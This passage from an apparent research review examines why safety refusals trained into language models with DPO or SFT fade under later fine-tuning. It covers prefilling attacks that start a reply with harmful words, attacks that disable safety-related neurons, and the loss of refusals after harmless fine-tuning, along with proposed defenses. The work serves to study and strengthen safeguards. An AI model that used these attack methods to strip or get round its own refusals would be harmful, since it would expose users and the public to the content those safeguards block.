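With DPO, NEST's advantage after further training is two to four points, much smaller than with SFT. On Alpaca and Vicuna, harmful responses rose more with NEST than with the dataset's pairs. The DPO experiments therefore support the claim that NEST leaves a model somewhat safer after further training, but not that it loses its refusals more slowly.

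The rule for choosing the preferred response may not matter much either. In a separate test on Alpaca, Zhang and colleagues kept the pool of safe candidates fixed and varied the rule:

| Chosen response | Harmful after DPO | Harmful after further SFT |
|---|---|---|
| NEST's rule | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Random safe response | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Safe response the model finds most likely | 14.8% | 58.6% |
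| Safe response the model finds least likely | 12.9% | 65.8% |

A random safe response did as well as NEST's rule. Choosing likely wording rather than unlikely wording made a difference of seven points after further SFT, which fits the outlier account, though most of the safety still disappeared. (The NEST model here starts at 13% harmful, against 58% in the main experiment on the same model, so some unexplained setting must differ between the two.)

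### Why the first few tokens matter

Another explanation for such losses, from Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. When they started the replies of untuned base models with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Since a base model already tends to continue a refusal once one is started, safety training can achieve a low harmfulness rate by changing only how responses begin.

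The chat models seem to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was far higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. If a reply already began with the first few words of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat often continued it.

DPO can make a harmful response unlikely by changing only its first token, because the loss depends only on the response's total log-probability. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token set of virus instructions by 16 nats. It could lower the first token's log-probability by all 16, reducing "Sure" from a probability of 0.9 to about one in ten million, or it could lower each token's by 0.08. The loss is the same either way, but in the first case, if the model begins with "Sure", the rest of the instructions are as likely as they were before training.

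DPO has one advantage over SFT on refusals. The rejected response is usually a complete harmful text, so the loss also pushes down the probability of its later tokens, given the harmful words before them. SFT on refusals never trains the model in those contexts. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, using three models that had lost their built-in refusals before the experiment. At positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses outside the training set, well beyond the first few tokens, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of each token by 3.3 nats on average, which makes a token about 27 times less likely.

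DPO didn't make the models robust, however. When a reply began with words from a harmful answer, the DPO models still produced harmful content in 34–60% of tests, compared with 82–89% before DPO. A model can avoid one set of harmful instructions and still write another. The measurement also can't show whether DPO suppressed harmful text specifically, since likelihood displacement can lower the probability of good text too.

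Kumar and colleagues got a deeper effect by ordering the pairs from easy to hard, splitting them into three stages, and replacing the reference model with the current policy after each stage. Average suppression rose to 9.0 nats per token, and harmful continuations fell to 15–29%. They didn't fine-tune these models on other data, so it is still unknown whether the deeper effect makes refusals more durable.

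There is more direct evidence that the opening tokens matter for durability. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that resists changes to them. It multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

where π_aligned is a frozen copy of the safe model. The idea resembles DPO's fading weight, with a separate β for each position. Every weight starts at 1. Once a token has gained 2 nats, its weight is 0.04 if β is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.90 if β is 0.1, the value from the sixth token on. The first token has a β of 0.5.

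Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, while fine-tuning with the constrained loss raised it only to 3.2%. For database queries, the rates after fine-tuning were 15.4% and 3.2%. The model learned both tasks about as well with either loss, but on mathematics the constraint lowered its accuracy by four points. Protecting five tokens was enough to preserve most of the refusals. The damage from ordinary fine-tuning varied a lot by task and model. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised Llama's rate only to 3.3%, and Gemma's rate stayed below 3% on all three tasks.

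### Refusals that depend on a few neurons

*Addition by Subtraction* examines how fragile refusals are by switching neurons off instead of retraining the model. Earlier work had found that refusals in chat models rely heavily on a small share of neurons, and that without those neurons a model answers harmful requests but keeps most of its general ability. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop anyone from disabling them.

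The method ranks these neurons by importance, then runs DPO while switching them off in groups, the most important first. Half of the 2,000 training examples are PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and the rest are harmless. By the end, all the identified neurons are off, so DPO has to train other parts of the network to produce refusals. The developer then switches the original neurons back on.

The paper's comparison with plain DPO uses Gemma 2 2B, a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. An attack looks for important neurons in each finished model and disables them. The harm score runs from 0 to 1.

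| Training | Harm score under attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2% |
| DPO, all neurons on | 0.52 | 7% |
| DPO, random neurons off | 0.50 | 6% |
| DPO, safety neurons off from the start | 0.38 | 3% |
| DPO, safety neurons off gradually | 0.23 | 4% |

(The paper's text describes plain DPO as refusing slightly fewer harmless prompts than the full method, but its own figures show the reverse. With 100 prompts, the difference is small anyway.)

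Plain DPO helped a little, but most of the weakness remained, as expected if its updates mainly strengthen the model's existing refusal mechanism. The last row shows that the DPO loss can also build refusals elsewhere in the model when that mechanism is blocked, so its effect is not always this narrow.

The full method also made four models more resistant to attacks that only reword the prompt. Gemma's average failure rate across ten such attacks fell from 42% to 13%. The paper reports no plain DPO result for these attacks, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training. The paper also excludes adversarial fine-tuning from its threat model, and spreading refusals over more neurons might not protect them from an update that changes every layer at once.

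### Do refusals fade faster than other trained behaviour?

Most of these experiments track only refusals, so they lack a control. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with another learned skill. When they trained aligned models on 100 harmless examples, attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. A model that had learned to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after the same kind of training.

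The contrast is large, but the two behaviours differ in more than their depth. Pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to answer science questions. Harmless instruction data also reinforces compliance, because the model does what the user asks in every example, and compliance competes with refusal but not with answering science questions. A fairer control would be a trained habit that the later data also contradicts, such as ending every answer about cooking with the same sentence. If that habit faded as quickly from the same starting rate, the fragility of refusals would be little evidence of a weakness specific to safety training.

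Guo and colleagues also converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores to see what remains in the model after its refusals fade. After the harmless fine-tuning, the scores of words typical of refusals still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of words typical of compliance rose more. Opening the reply with a refusal phrase cut attack success by 50%, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. The later training made refusals rarer without removing the model's means of refusing, much as DPO leaves toxic vectors in the weights.

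They locate the change in the last layers. In part of the final layer, the refusals' sensitivity to small weight changes rose about elevenfold, compared with 1.2-fold for the science answers. They also swapped internal states between the models before and after fine-tuning, and swapping those of the final layer affected refusal most. This second result adds little, because changing the final state has to change the behaviour. The subtraction test by Raina and colleagues has the same limitation.

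Later fine-tuning can also weaken trained abilities other than refusal. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models with 3 to 32 billion parameters safer, then fine-tuned them on mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their starting point, though larger models lost less. In another experiment, they trained models on mathematics and then on code. Mathematical accuracy was 22% higher after a training method designed to resist forgetting than after standard reinforcement learning, so skills learned through the standard method are vulnerable too. Refusals may still be unusually fragile, but these results show that forgetting, including the loss of safety training, also happens with methods other than DPO.

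### Do DPO refusals last longer than SFT refusals?

No experiment described here teaches the same model the same refusals with SFT and with DPO, matches the two versions' refusal rates, and then fine-tunes both on the same data. The closest comparison is between the two Mistral models trained with NEST. Further training raised the share of harmful responses from 10.5% to 70.1% after safety SFT, and from 0.2% to 71.3% after safety DPO. But the SFT run started from a pretrained model and the DPO run from an instruction-tuned one, and they used different safety data, so the similar final rates could be a coincidence.

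Guo and colleagues report the same collapse across the kinds of alignment they tested, including SFT and DPO. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the weight changes from safety training with those from other fine-tuning and finds them entangled, including in a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. If this also holds for larger models, a developer couldn't preserve DPO's refusals by protecting a separate set of directions in the weights.

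More safety training seems to help refusals survive later fine-tuning. *LoX* (2025) applied DPO to Llama 2 7B with different amounts of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, including mathematics. Models trained on more preference pairs kept more of their safety. The larger datasets may have helped by covering a wider variety of harmful requests, or just by adding training steps and making refusal more probable relative to compliance. A developer could test these explanations by training one model on many different pairs and another on repeated passes over a few, with the same number of steps.
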